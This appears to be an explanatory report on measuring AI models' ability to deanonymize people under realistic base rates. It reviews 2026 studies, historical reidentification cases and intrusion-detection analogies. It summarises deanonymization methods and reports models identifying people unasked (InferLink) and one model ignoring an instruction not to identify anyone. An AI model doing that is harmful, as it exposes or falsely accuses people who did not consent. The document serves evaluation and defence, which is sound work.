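# How dangerous capability evaluations should report identification accuracy under realistic base rates

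## What it means to test whether an AI can identify people

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm if somebody misused the model or the model itself went wrong. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early statement of the idea by researchers from several AI companies and universities, gives offensive hacking and strong manipulation as examples. Developers run many of these tests themselves. They also bring in outside evaluators before a release, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) complain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access to the model and little time. Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute has typically examined new models before their public release, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI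 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Its much smaller American counterpart has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Evaluation results can affect a model's safeguards and deployment. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sends any result above a critical threshold to senior leadership, who must approve the countermeasures before deployment. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to upgrade its safeguards once a model reached certain capability thresholds, and since February 2026 the policy has also involved published reports that quantify risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company policies of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Testing conventions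 are still changing, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft open for public comment until February 2027.

Dangerous capability evaluations can measure, among other things, how well an AI identifies people. A program that can work out who wrote a set of anonymous posts would be useful to a stalker, or to a government looking for dissidents. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do this.

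### Comparison, search and selection

"Identifying people" covers three different tasks, and a score on one of them tells you little about the others.

Comparison means deciding whether one person is behind two profiles that somebody has already picked out. Researchers in authorship analysis have studied this for years, for instance in the PAN contests, which used writing style and collections of around 100 authors. The answer is either yes or no, so if half the pairs are matches, a coin toss is right half the time.

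In a search, the system is given one anonymous account and a pool of people, and must find which of them, if any, owns the account. With 10,000 candidates, a random guess is almost always wrong. A search usually includes comparing two profiles. For example, the system of Lermen and colleagues narrows the pool to a shortlist, picks the most likely candidate and then closely checks that candidate against the account. This pair is much harder to judge than two profiles drawn at random, because it looks like the best match among thousands.

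Selection starts from a description rather than a particular account. The goal is to list everyone in a population who fits it, such as every critic of the government in a city. In effect, this requires a separate decision about each inhabitant, most of whom should be left off the list.

### One hundred anonymous accounts

Suppose a tester has 100 anonymous accounts from a forum and 1,000 named profiles from a professional network. Each account is a *query*, meaning the text, account or trace whose owner the system has to find. The profiles are the *candidate pool*, and its size is written N, so here N is 1,000. Sixty of the accounts belong to people in the pool, and the other 40 do not. The share of queries that have a true match is the *base rate*, written π, so here π is 60%. For each query, the system either gives one name or names nobody, and naming nobody is an *abstention*.

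| | Right person named | Wrong person named | Nobody named | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner in the pool | 45 | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Owner not in the pool | – | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| All accounts | 45 | 9 | 46 | 100 |

*Recall*, also called the true positive rate or TPR, is the share of queries with a true match for which the system names the right person, which here is 45 of 60, or 75%. The *wrong-match rate* is the share of those same queries for which it names the wrong person, which is 5 of 60, or 8.3%. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of queries without a true match for which the system names somebody, which is 4 of 40, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of all names given that are correct, which is 45 of 54, or 83%. Precision depends on the base rate because, unlike the other three figures, it combines queries with and without a true match.

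The system gives its best candidate a confidence score, names that person if the score is above a *threshold*, and abstains otherwise. If the tester lowers the threshold, some of the 46 abstentions become names. At most 10 of those new names can be right, because the other 36 abstentions concern people who are not in the pool.

Many of the nine wrong names will belong to *look-alikes*, candidates who closely resemble the true owner, such as a programmer of the same age who worked at the same company. Forensic scientists call this a close non-match. Look-alikes are especially dangerous when the true owner is missing from the pool, because there is no better candidate to outscore them.

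The remaining terms come from forensic science and concern a single pair, one account and one profile. Suppose the anonymous writer keeps bees and once lived in Oslo, and a profile in the pool mentions both facts. The *random match probability* is the chance that an unrelated person's profile would fit by coincidence, say 1 in 500. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable this fit is if the account and the profile belong to the same person than if they belong to different people. If the writer's own profile would certainly mention both facts, the ratio is 1 divided by 1/500, which is 500.

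The *prior odds* are the odds that the pair comes from one person before considering the bees. There is a 60% chance that the owner is in the pool, spread evenly over 1,000 profiles, so the odds for any one profile are about 1 to 1,666. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives the *posterior odds*, which take the evidence into account. They are about 3 to 10, or a 23% chance, so the match is more likely to be wrong than right even though only one stranger in 500 would fit this well.

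Most of these terms also apply to selection, with "person screened" replacing "query". Recall becomes the share of the people sought who are listed, and the counterpart of FPIR is the share of everyone else who is listed. The wrong-match rate has no counterpart, because no one is listed in place of someone else.

Papers may use other names for the same errors. Lermen and colleagues call the wrong-match rate the "false match rate". In biometrics, the field of fingerprint and face recognition, that term means the share of comparisons between two *different* people that a system wrongly accepts as a match. Because the two rates have different denominators, readers should check which one a paper uses. For example, comparing 100 accounts with 1,000 profiles takes 100,000 comparisons, of which 99,940 involve two different people. If the nine wrong names were the only false matches among them, the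 biometric false match rate would be 0.009%, while the wrong-match rate for the same system on the same data would be 8.3%.

### Closed-world and open-world tests

In a *closed-world test*, every query has a true match in the candidate pool. In an *open-world test*, some queries have no match, and the correct response to those is to name nobody. Removing the 40 accounts without a match from the example makes it a closed-world test. Recall stays at 75%, but precision rises to 45 of 50, or 90%, even though the system has not changed. The FPIR can no longer be measured because every remaining query has a match.

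Researchers have already had this argument in the neighbouring field of website fingerprinting, which tries to tell which site a user of the anonymity network Tor is visiting from the pattern of the encrypted traffic. Some studies assumed a closed world, in which the user could visit only a small set of sites, all of which the attacker had trained on. Critics called that unrealistic, because no attacker can collect data on every site. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam, Juarez and colleagues, 2018) compared algorithms in detail in a closed world of 95 sites, and then added 20,000 sites that the attacker was not looking for to get a more realistic estimate. Using both tests seems sensible, because a closed-world test can show which of two methods is better at picking the right candidate, but not how either behaves when there is no right candidate.

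A test can be closed-world even when the pool of candidates is huge. In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave a model web search and asked it to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The model had no list of candidates, so the pool was in effect the whole web. But the researchers had chosen users who linked to their LinkedIn profile in their forum bio, and had then removed the names and links from what the model saw. All 338 therefore had a public profile, and the base rate was 100%. That makes the test closed-world by the definition above, though the paper reserves that label for its later experiments with fixed databases. A stalker using the same tool would also encounter accounts whose owners have no public page under their own name, and any name the tool gave for those accounts would be wrong.

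Testers have a decent reason to work this way. They need to know the correct answer to score the system's answer, and users who link their own accounts provide it. Lermen and colleagues describe the assumption that every query has a match as a best case. They drop this assumption in a separate experiment on Reddit users, where 5,000 queries have a match in the pool and another 5,000 do not.

### From voter lists to film ratings

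People were matching anonymous records to names long before language models. In the 1990s, many American states collected hospital records that omitted patients' names but included their postcode, birth date and sex. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three facts for 54,805 voters, along with their names and addresses. Anyone who matches the two lists on those facts can put names to diagnoses. Sweeney's earliest example, according to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, was the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

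In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated from the 1990 census that the three facts were likely to make 87% of the US population unique. Replacing the postcode with the county lowered the figure to 18%. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle repeated the analysis on the 2000 census and got 63% instead of 87%.

Neither percentage is a success rate, because the searcher still needs a list that names the unique person. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes a later study by Sweeney's team of 1,130 volunteers in a genetics project. About 579 had given all three facts, and the team matched 241 of them, or 42%, to a name. The precision, meaning the share of those names that were right, was between 84 and 97%, with the higher figure allowing for nicknames. The 42% is the share of queries that received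 any name, right or wrong. Calculating recall would also require knowing how many of the 579 appeared in the voter rolls and other records that the team searched.

The other famous case began in October 2006, when Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed, so that outsiders could help improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings and their dates was enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks.

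Netflix had released records for only about one subscriber in eight, so the person sought might well be missing from the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov accounted for this by defining success to require that the algorithm name nobody when the record is missing. Their algorithm abstained unless the best candidate's score beat the runner-up's by more than 1.5 standard deviations. They ran an open-world test with a base rate of one half by giving the algorithm a few facts from a random record and having it search once with the record present and once with it deleted. With enough facts, it usually found the record in the first search and reported no match in the second.

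"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" gives less evidence from its test on real people. The test looked in the Netflix data for a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, whose ratings were public, and found two. Their matches beat the runners-up by 28 and 15 standard deviations, while the margin for nearly all the other users was no more than 2, so both matches are probably right. But nobody could confirm them, and the paper warns that the result implies nothing about what share of IMDb users could be found. The paper then infers one man's politics, and perhaps his religion, from the ratings in the matched record. If the match was wrong, it attributed a stranger's opinions to him.

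### Exposure and accusation

An identification system can expose an author by naming them correctly, which takes away the protection of anonymity. It can also accuse somebody else, who may then face the harassment, dismissal or police visit meant for the real author. In the example with 100 accounts, the system exposes 45 people and wrongly accuses nine.

Exposure and false accusation also harm different people. Somebody who fears exposure can post less or leave out identifying details, but a wrongly accused person may never have used the forum and so have nothing to delete. Published work has paid far more attention to exposure. The potential harms that Lermen and colleagues list include stalking, the unmasking of activists, surveillance by companies and governments, and a chilling effect on speech. All of these fall on people whom the system identifies correctly or who fear that it will.

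A report that gives only recall leaves out false accusations and can make a bad system look safe. Suppose a second system, tested on the same 100 accounts, names ten owners correctly and 40 people wrongly. Its recall is 17%, against 75% for the system in the table, so an evaluator worried about exposure would consider it safer. But if its operator believes the names, it would lead to more than four times as many false accusations.

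## What recent tests of language models found

Researchers published at least five sets of identification tests in 2026. All of them report how many people a model identified correctly, and some also report how many it got wrong, but only one was designed to measure what happens when there is nobody to find.

### Searching the open web

The most direct test is to give a model an anonymous profile and a search engine and ask it who the person is. Lermen and colleagues did this with their 338 Hacker News users. They summarised each user's posts in a short profile and gave it to an agent, a language model that decides what to search for next. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86. (These add up to 337, so one user is unaccounted for.) Its recall was 67%, its wrong-match rate 7% and its precision 90%. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

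The same agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. Of 25 people who posted in academic forums under usernames that revealed their real names, it got 13 right and 5 wrong and abstained on 7, a precision of 72%. Of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn address to have their résumé reviewed, it got 9 right and 1 wrong and abstained on 26, a precision of 90%. These percentages are rough, since one more wrong answer in the second group would have lowered its precision to 82%.

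All three groups contain only people whose identity the researchers had already confirmed, and such people are hard to find in large numbers. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoids this shortage by using invented interviews. The researchers collected facts about 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users say who they are and answer questions. The facts came from web pages these people had linked to. A language model then wrote a fictional interview with each person about using AI at work, and the researchers redacted names and other direct identifiers. Thirty human judges tried to tell a sample of these interviews from real ones and were right 49% of the time, which is about chance. Each interview describes a real person with a public web page, so every query has a match.

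Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each combining a model, a level of reasoning effort, and either search access or none. They told the models to identify the interviewee, let most configurations run up to ten searches, and removed search results from r/IAmA. The best five configurations each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees.

That figure uses a looser standard than recall as defined earlier, because a model could offer several names for one interview and succeeded if any of them was right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, for example, proposed 2,087 candidates for the 822 interviews. Among the six strongest configurations with search, 18 to 45% of all candidates were correct. When Wen and Li counted only candidates the model had marked as high or very high confidence, precision rose to 89 to 97%. Someone misusing the model who ignored its less confident answers would therefore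 make few mistakes, at least on a set of people who all have a public page.

The scoring rule for names was also loose. It accepted any name spelled similarly enough to the right one, and under the paper's similarity measure and cut-off, "John Stone" would count as a match for "John Smith". This probably inflates the scores only slightly, since a wrong candidate will rarely have such a similar name.

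In another test from the same paper, software masked the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews, and at least one model still identified 85% of the interviewees. This figure is easy to misread because the researchers had drawn the 143 interviews from those that at least one configuration had already solved. It is therefore not directly comparable with the much lower 48% that the best configuration managed on the unmasked text.

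Another test used the same 143 interviews with a prompt that told the models not to identify anyone. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning effort went from 95% correct to zero because it named nobody. Llama 4 Maverick went from 43% to 48%, so the instruction did not restrain it. Some models can evidently abstain when told to, but evaluators who only ask for names will not learn which ones.

### Real interviews without an answer key

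Wen and Li modelled their interviews on a real collection of 1,250 that Anthropic published in December 2025, after redacting some details. In those interviews, an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI. The 125 scientists in the collection were an obvious target because the interviewer had asked them to describe a recent research project, and research projects tend to be published in papers that name their authors.

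In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) first used a model to pick out 24 interviews that mentioned a publication. An agent then searched the web for each publication and rated its confidence in what it found. Seven interviews received the top rating. Li checked these by hand and accepted six. In the seventh, the paper was probably still under review, and the agent had found other papers by mostly the same authors.

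The headline figure of 6 in 24 therefore counts publications, not people. Some of the six were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, but a paper with five authors leaves five possible interviewees.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists talked about past research. It named 11 people and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names right and two wrong. A third group (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*) confirmed six identities among the same 125 scientists. None of the groups published the names, for good reason, so they cannot compare their lists. Ko and colleagues write that they do not know whether their six are the same as Li's.

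Li matched six of 24 scientists (25%) and Lermen and colleagues matched nine of 33 (27%), but each study chose its own denominator by filtering out interviews that offered little to search for. Of all 125 scientists, Li matched 5% and Lermen and colleagues matched 7%.

A bigger problem is that nobody has a list of the interviewees' true identities to check the matches against. The researchers judged each match by how well the person fitted the interview, but the agent had searched the whole web for someone who fitted it. A wrong person who fitted well enough for the agent to choose could easily pass the researchers' check too. Lermen and colleagues rejected two names because something in the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. If the agent named a wrong person whose profile did not contradict the transcript, that person was counted among the nine successes. The researchers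 acknowledge that they cannot fully verify the accuracy of either their own experiment or Li's.

Wen and Li tried to replace some of this judgement with repetition, and tested all 1,250 interviews. In the first pass, the model gave a confident answer for 124 of them, but in 60 of those cases it had found Anthropic's own dataset, and in three a business. After a second attempt at the 60, the researchers had 72 interviews for which the model had named an individual. They ran each of these up to four times and kept a match only if the model named the same person at least three times. Forty-two interviews passed, and one more match came from a method in which the researchers never openly asked for an identity, for a total of 43, or 3.4% of the collection.

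So 30 of the 72 names failed the repeat lookup, which is a reason to be cautious about single runs. Passing proves less than failing, since a model can make the same mistake four times. The count also depends on the criterion for identification. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's attack to the same 1,250 interviews and counted 53 cases, but it accepted evidence that pointed to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

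These interviews come closer to real use than any of the tests with verified users. Some interviewees must have left no public trace that would identify them, but researchers cannot calculate an FPIR or even a recall rate without knowing which ones.

Ko and colleagues had the same difficulty with two other collections. The first was the set of search histories that AOL released in 2006 without users' names. They gave an agent 40 of these histories and could confirm the identity it proposed in ten cases. They had chosen these 40 because the searches kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so the result does not imply that a quarter of AOL's users are identifiable. The second was a set of ChatGPT conversations from their own group, which had at most 12 potential users. The agent correctly named one member of the group from 30 masked conversations. Ko and colleagues report only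 the identities they could confirm in both collections, so it is unclear how many wrong names the agent produced.

### Searching a fixed pool

Lermen and colleagues ran three larger tests in which the system searched a fixed pool instead of the web. They could vary the threshold in these tests, and they report *recall at a given precision*. For recall at 99% precision, for example, they set the threshold so that 99% of the names the system gives are right, then measure the share of true matches it still finds.

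The first test reverses the web search by starting from a known person and looking for their anonymous account, as a stalker might. The researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 active Hacker News users. Every profile had a match in the pool, because the researchers again used people who had linked the two accounts themselves. Recall was 45.1% at 99% precision, or roughly 445 correct accounts and four or five wrong ones. An adaptation of the method that Narayanan and Shmatikov used on the Netflix data reached 0.1% recall, or about one person.

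Accepting 90% precision raised recall to 54.2%, adding about 90 right answers and about 55 wrong ones.

In the second test, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both the main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as if they came from different accounts. The system had to match the two sets using only the users' opinions about films. Every query had a match, and the researchers had dropped users whose two sets had no film in common. Even so, recall at 99% precision was only 2.8%. The system often had little to work with, because 48% of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. Among those with ten or more films in common, recall was 17%.

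In the third test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments by date, with a one-year gap between the earlier and later halves. The 5,000 earlier halves were the queries. The pool held the 5,000 matching later halves and another 5,000 from unrelated users, so every query again had a match. Recall was 67.3% at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%. The system achieved this by comparing its proposed matches with one another and ranking them by plausibility. That only works with a large batch of queries, so someone trying to unmask one particular person could not use this method.

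At 99% precision, the same team got recall of 2.8, 38.4 and 45.1%, depending on the material and the version of the system. A sentence such as "language models can identify 45% of users" leaves out the precision, the material and the system version, all of which affect the number. The researchers could find the threshold for 99% precision because they knew the right answers, whereas someone misusing the system would have to guess where to set it.

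Lermen and colleagues used the same dated comments for their open-world experiment with 5,000 unmatched queries. They estimated the FPIR and used it to calculate results at other base rates, but only for two simpler versions of the system. In the full version, the ranking makes each answer depend on the other queries, so they would have had to rerun it many times, which was too expensive. The paper therefore gives no FPIR for the 38.4%, although it is the only one in the group to treat the subject seriously.

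Ko and colleagues reused the Netflix data. They drew pools of 1,000 subscribers and, for each target, gave a model a few of that person's ratings with some of the scores and dates altered. Exactly one record in each pool belonged to the target. GPT-5 found that record 99% of the time when given eight ratings. With two ratings, its accuracy was 79%, compared with 56 to 60% for the older algorithm.

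Claude 4.5 found 53% with two ratings. In the failures the researchers examined, it often left several plausible candidates unresolved, whereas GPT-5 used weaker clues, such as how close the dates were, to choose one. Not choosing could only lower Claude's score in this test, because there was always a right answer and the success rate counts a wrong name the same as no name. If the record had been missing from the pool, not choosing would have been correct. The comparison with the older algorithm has a similar weakness. That algorithm abstains unless one candidate stands out, so some of GPT-5's lead may come from guessing more readily.

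### Identifying people without being asked

Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark, InferLink, to test whether models link people's records when the user has asked for something else. Each test case contains two tables of ten invented records, and one of the tables is anonymous. Exactly one person appears in both tables, and two unusual details identify that person. In one example, the tables hold a shop's purchase records and its anonymous product reviews.

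The test uses the same tables with three different requests. The innocent request is for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. The second is to find anyone who appears in both tables, and the third is to find a named customer's anonymous record. There are 20 pairs of tables for each of three kinds of clue, and using each pair with all three requests makes 180 cases.

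| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anybody in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a named customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 identified the person the tables had in common in about three quarters of the cases where nobody had asked it to. An instruction to protect privacy reduced its identification rate on the named customers from 98% to 3%, but also reduced its score for completing the legitimate task from 0.99 to 0.45.

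InferLink shows that a harmless request can end in an identification, which tests that use only explicit requests for a name would miss. It is much less useful for measuring accuracy. Each table has ten records and there are no near-duplicates, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, so the model rarely has to distinguish the right person from someone similar. A case also counts as a success if the right person comes up at any point in the conversation, even if the model suggested other people first. Every pair of tables has a person in common, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model that has to find "anybody in both tables" would invent a match when there is none. Since the tables are artificial, adding some pairs with no overlap would be easy.

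### One text and nothing else

Even with search switched off, three open-weight models in AgentDoxx identified between 15 and 28% of the interviewees, using only what they had learned in training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave a model a single text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web access, no list of candidates and no other samples of the author's writing, and they prompted it to give its best answer "even when you are unsure".

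Their largest collection consists of 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One member of the team had helped run the conference, and he alone handled the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, compared with 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 37.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, 22.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

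The denominator is the number of reviews, so someone who wrote ten reviews counts ten times. Desai and colleagues report both per-comment and per-person rates for their Reddit test. Fable 5.2 found the username behind 31% of 1,258 recent comments and identified 26% of the 860 commenters at least once. The 69% in the paper's abstract applies only to comments by users with more than 500 posts over the previous year. Accuracy depended heavily on how much information the model already had about the author. It is also rising quickly. Opus 5.5, released less than two months before Fable 5.2, found the username for 17% of the same comments.

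When Fable 5.2 failed to identify the author of a Reddit comment, it usually gave another username. It failed to reply to only 14 of the 1,258 comments, and it called the author anonymous 151 times across all the collections where the paper counts such answers. Even if all 151 of those answers were about Reddit comments, it would still have named a wrong or nonexistent account for about 700 comments.

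This follows from the prompt. A model that obeys an instruction to answer even when unsure will name somebody for every text, including texts by people it has no information about, so its FPIR will be 100%. The researchers also asked for a confidence score with each answer, and a user could discard answers with low scores. But every text in the collection has a known author, and the paper gives no separate error rate for texts whose author the model could not have named.

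One of its smaller experiments unintentionally comes close to providing such a rate. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, told it that each review's author must be on the list, and tested it on 2,000 of the reviews. Accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. Some reviewers had chosen not to appear on the list, so the model could have reached at most 84.1%.

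That makes it an open-world test with a base rate of 84.1%. For the reviews whose author was on the list, recall was about 90%, considerably higher than the published figure. For the other 318 or so, the prompt did not allow the model to abstain, and any reviewer it picked from the list was wrong. The paper does not report how many of these reviews the model attributed to someone.

### The tests side by side

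In the table below, "unknown" means that nobody knows how many of the people could have been found. The abstention entry shows whether the system could decline to name anyone, either in its answer or through a threshold.

| Study | Task | Pool | Queries with a match | Abstention allowed | Headline figure | FPIR measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Scientists' interviews to publications | Open web | Unknown | Yes | 6 of 24, judged by hand | No |
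| Lermen and colleagues | Hacker News accounts to names | Open web | 100% | Yes | 226 of 338 right, 25 wrong | No |
| Lermen and colleagues | Scientists' interviews to names | Open web | Unknown | Yes | 9 of 33 right, 2 wrong, judged by hand | No |
| Lermen and colleagues | LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 100% | Yes | 45.1% recall at 99% precision | No |
| Lermen and colleagues | Film comments across Reddit forums | 9,781 | 100% | Yes | 2.8% recall at 99% precision | No |
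| Lermen and colleagues | Earlier to later Reddit comments | 10,000 | 100% | Yes | 38.4% recall at 99% precision | Only for simpler versions, with 5,000 extra queries |
| Ko and colleagues | Two film ratings to a Netflix record | 1,000 | 100% | Not scored separately | 79% (GPT-5) | No |
| Ko and colleagues | InferLink: shared person in two tables | 10 records per table | 100% | Not scored separately | 13–77% unasked, 48–92% when asked to find anybody | No |
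| Wen and Li | Simulated interviews to names | Open web | 100% | Yes | 47.0–48.3% (best five), several names allowed | No |
| Wen and Li | Real interviews to names | Open web | Unknown | Yes | 43 of 1,250, by repeated runs | No |
| Desai and colleagues | Peer reviews to reviewers | No list | 100% | Discouraged by the prompt | 55.5% of 15,136 reviews | No |
| Desai and colleagues | Reddit comments to usernames | No list | 100% | Discouraged by the prompt | 31% of 1,258 comments | No |

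## How the base rate changes precision

A closed-world test counts only the wrong names a system gives when the right person is among the candidates. In real use, the system also names people for queries that have no match, and all of those names are wrong. As true matches become rarer, the system gives more of these wrong names for each person it identifies correctly. A tester who has measured how often each kind of mistake happens can calculate precision for any base rate without running the test again.

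### From three rates to precision

In the earlier example, a system searched for the owners of 100 forum accounts, 60 of which had an owner in the pool. Its recall was 75%, its wrong-match rate 8.3% and its FPIR 10%, and 83% of the names it gave were right. Suppose somebody runs the same system on 10,000 accounts, of which only 100 have an owner in the pool. It will name the right owner for about 75 of those 100 accounts and the wrong person for about 8. It will also wrongly name somebody for about 990 of the 9,900 accounts with no owner in the pool. Only 75 of its 1,073 names will be right, so its precision falls to 7% even though its recall and both error rates are unchanged.

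The general formula follows the same steps. A share π of all queries have a match. The system names the right person for a fraction TPR of these, so right names make up π·TPR of all queries. Wrong names for the same group make up π times the wrong-match rate. The other queries, a share of 1 − π, have no match and add (1 − π)·FPIR wrong names. Precision is the right names divided by all the names:

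**precision(π) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·wrong-match rate + (1 − π)·FPIR)**

Lermen and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix. It works because recall and the wrong-match rate depend only on the queries with a match, while FPIR depends only on those without one. Changing the mix of queries therefore doesn't change these three rates, provided the new accounts resemble the ones in the test. A tester can measure the rates on any mix, such as half with a match and half without, and then calculate precision at other base rates.

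At a base rate of 100%, the last term in the denominator disappears and precision is TPR / (TPR + wrong-match rate). A closed-world test reports this value, which is the highest precision the system can reach at a given threshold under any base rate. When matches are rare, the last term dominates and precision is roughly π·TPR / FPIR, so if matches become ten times rarer, precision falls by about a factor of ten.

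Rearranging the formula gives the highest FPIR that still allows a chosen precision P:

**FPIR ≤ π/(1 − π) × (TPR × (1 − P)/P − wrong-match rate)**

For the forum system to reach 80% precision at a base rate of 1%, its FPIR would have to fall from 10% to about 0.1%, with no loss of recall. Recall must hold because, as Wang (2018) points out in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, anyone can lower a false positive rate by discarding answers at random. Discarding half of the names would halve all three rates and leave precision unchanged.

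### The agent that was right 90% of the time

Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent named 226 of 338 Hacker News users correctly and 25 wrongly, giving a recall of 66.9%, a wrong-match rate of 7.4% and a precision of 90%. They did not measure the agent's FPIR, so any precision calculated for a lower base rate depends on an assumed FPIR.

A simple assumption is that the agent would name somebody for 7.4% of the accounts without a match, the same rate at which it named the wrong person in the test. Out of 1,000 accounts, 100 of which have a match, it would name 67 people correctly. It would name the wrong person for 7 of the other matched accounts and somebody for 67 of the 900 accounts without a match. Precision would be about 47% at this 10% base rate and about 8% at a base rate of 1%.

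The real FPIR could well be higher. The agent failed to identify 111 of the 338 users, and for 25 of those (22.5%) it gave a wrong name instead of abstaining. If the agent behaves the same way when the owner is absent as when it fails to find an owner who is present, 22.5% is the better guess. But it might abstain nearly every time it finds nobody who fits, so the table shows the precision at an FPIR of 1% as well as at the two higher rates.

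| Base rate | FPIR of 1% | FPIR of 7.4% | FPIR of 22.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 89% | 82% | 69% |
| 10% | 80% | 47% | 24% |
| 1% | 39% | 8% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The first row is the same in all three columns, so a closed-world test cannot distinguish between these agents. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this particular agent produces a single, fixed combination of precision and recall, so someone using it could not raise the threshold to compensate.

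Including queries without a match helps, but a test is still easy when they make up half the total. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes such a test, in which an agent looks for articles by chosen authors and half of the articles are by other people. As the second row shows, a base rate of 50% lowers precision only modestly, even for an agent that would be nearly useless at 1%. The paper also uses the term "open-world attack", but only to mean that the agent starts without a chosen target. The score for that attack depends on whether the true author is among the agent's top one or three suggestions, so the agent gets no credit for declining to name anyone.

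The precision of confident answers also depends on the mix of queries. Desai and colleagues found that when Claude Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right author 87% of the time. They conclude that someone could rely on the model's confident answers. About a quarter of its answers reached that threshold, so roughly 22% of all answers were confident and right, and 3% were confident and wrong.

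Many of the texts behind those figures were by authors familiar to the model. In five runs of the Reddit test, the model was right every time for 93% of the comments by the users most familiar to it, but for only 0.4% of the comments by users entirely unfamiliar to it. If recognisable authors were ten times rarer and confident mistakes stayed at 3% of all answers, about 40% of the confident answers would be right, instead of 87%. The model might make fewer confident mistakes about unfamiliar authors, but finding that out would require counting its confident answers on their texts separately.

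### Too many alarms

The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer network and raise an alarm when something looks like an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system because attacks are so rare. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging how likely something is from the evidence without considering how common it is.

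Lecture slides from UBC (2012) illustrate the argument with typical figures of a million log records and one or two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in about ten records. With two intrusions, 20 records in a million should trigger an alarm. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 2% of its alarms will be real. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag at most one harmless record in 100,000.

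Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated how many analysts it would take to check a network detector's false alarms. A large network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011 would handle about 120 million data packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.37% of them, which Erbacher considered typical or even optimistic for the field, it would produce some 442,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, checking them would take nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. A false alarm rate that looks tiny in a results table can therefore be too high for practical use, although real systems would need fewer analysts because they group alarms and discard obvious duplicates.

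Erbacher also objects to judging performance by accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. With the numbers in the UBC slides, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.998% accurate. An identification system that names nobody would be just as accurate in a population where matches are equally rare.

Erbacher also complains that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Some mean the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm, which corresponds to FPIR. Others mean the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus precision and already depends on the base rate of the test. Using that number in place of FPIR in the formula would give a meaningless answer.

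### Website fingerprinting and r-precision

The closest parallel to searching for a person is website fingerprinting, which means working out which page a user is visiting from their encrypted Tor traffic. Tor sends the traffic through several relays, but an attacker watching the user's connection, such as an internet provider, can still see its timing, direction and amount. The attacker visits a set of *monitored* pages many times, records these patterns and trains a program to recognise them in the user's traffic. A visit to a monitored page is like a query with a match, and a visit to any other page is like one without.

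Early attacks aimed for high recall, which is sensible in a closed world, but in an open world false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections. According to *RegulaTor* (2020), a paper on defending against these attacks, the Tor community discussed this possibility, and researchers have since tried to maximise precision.

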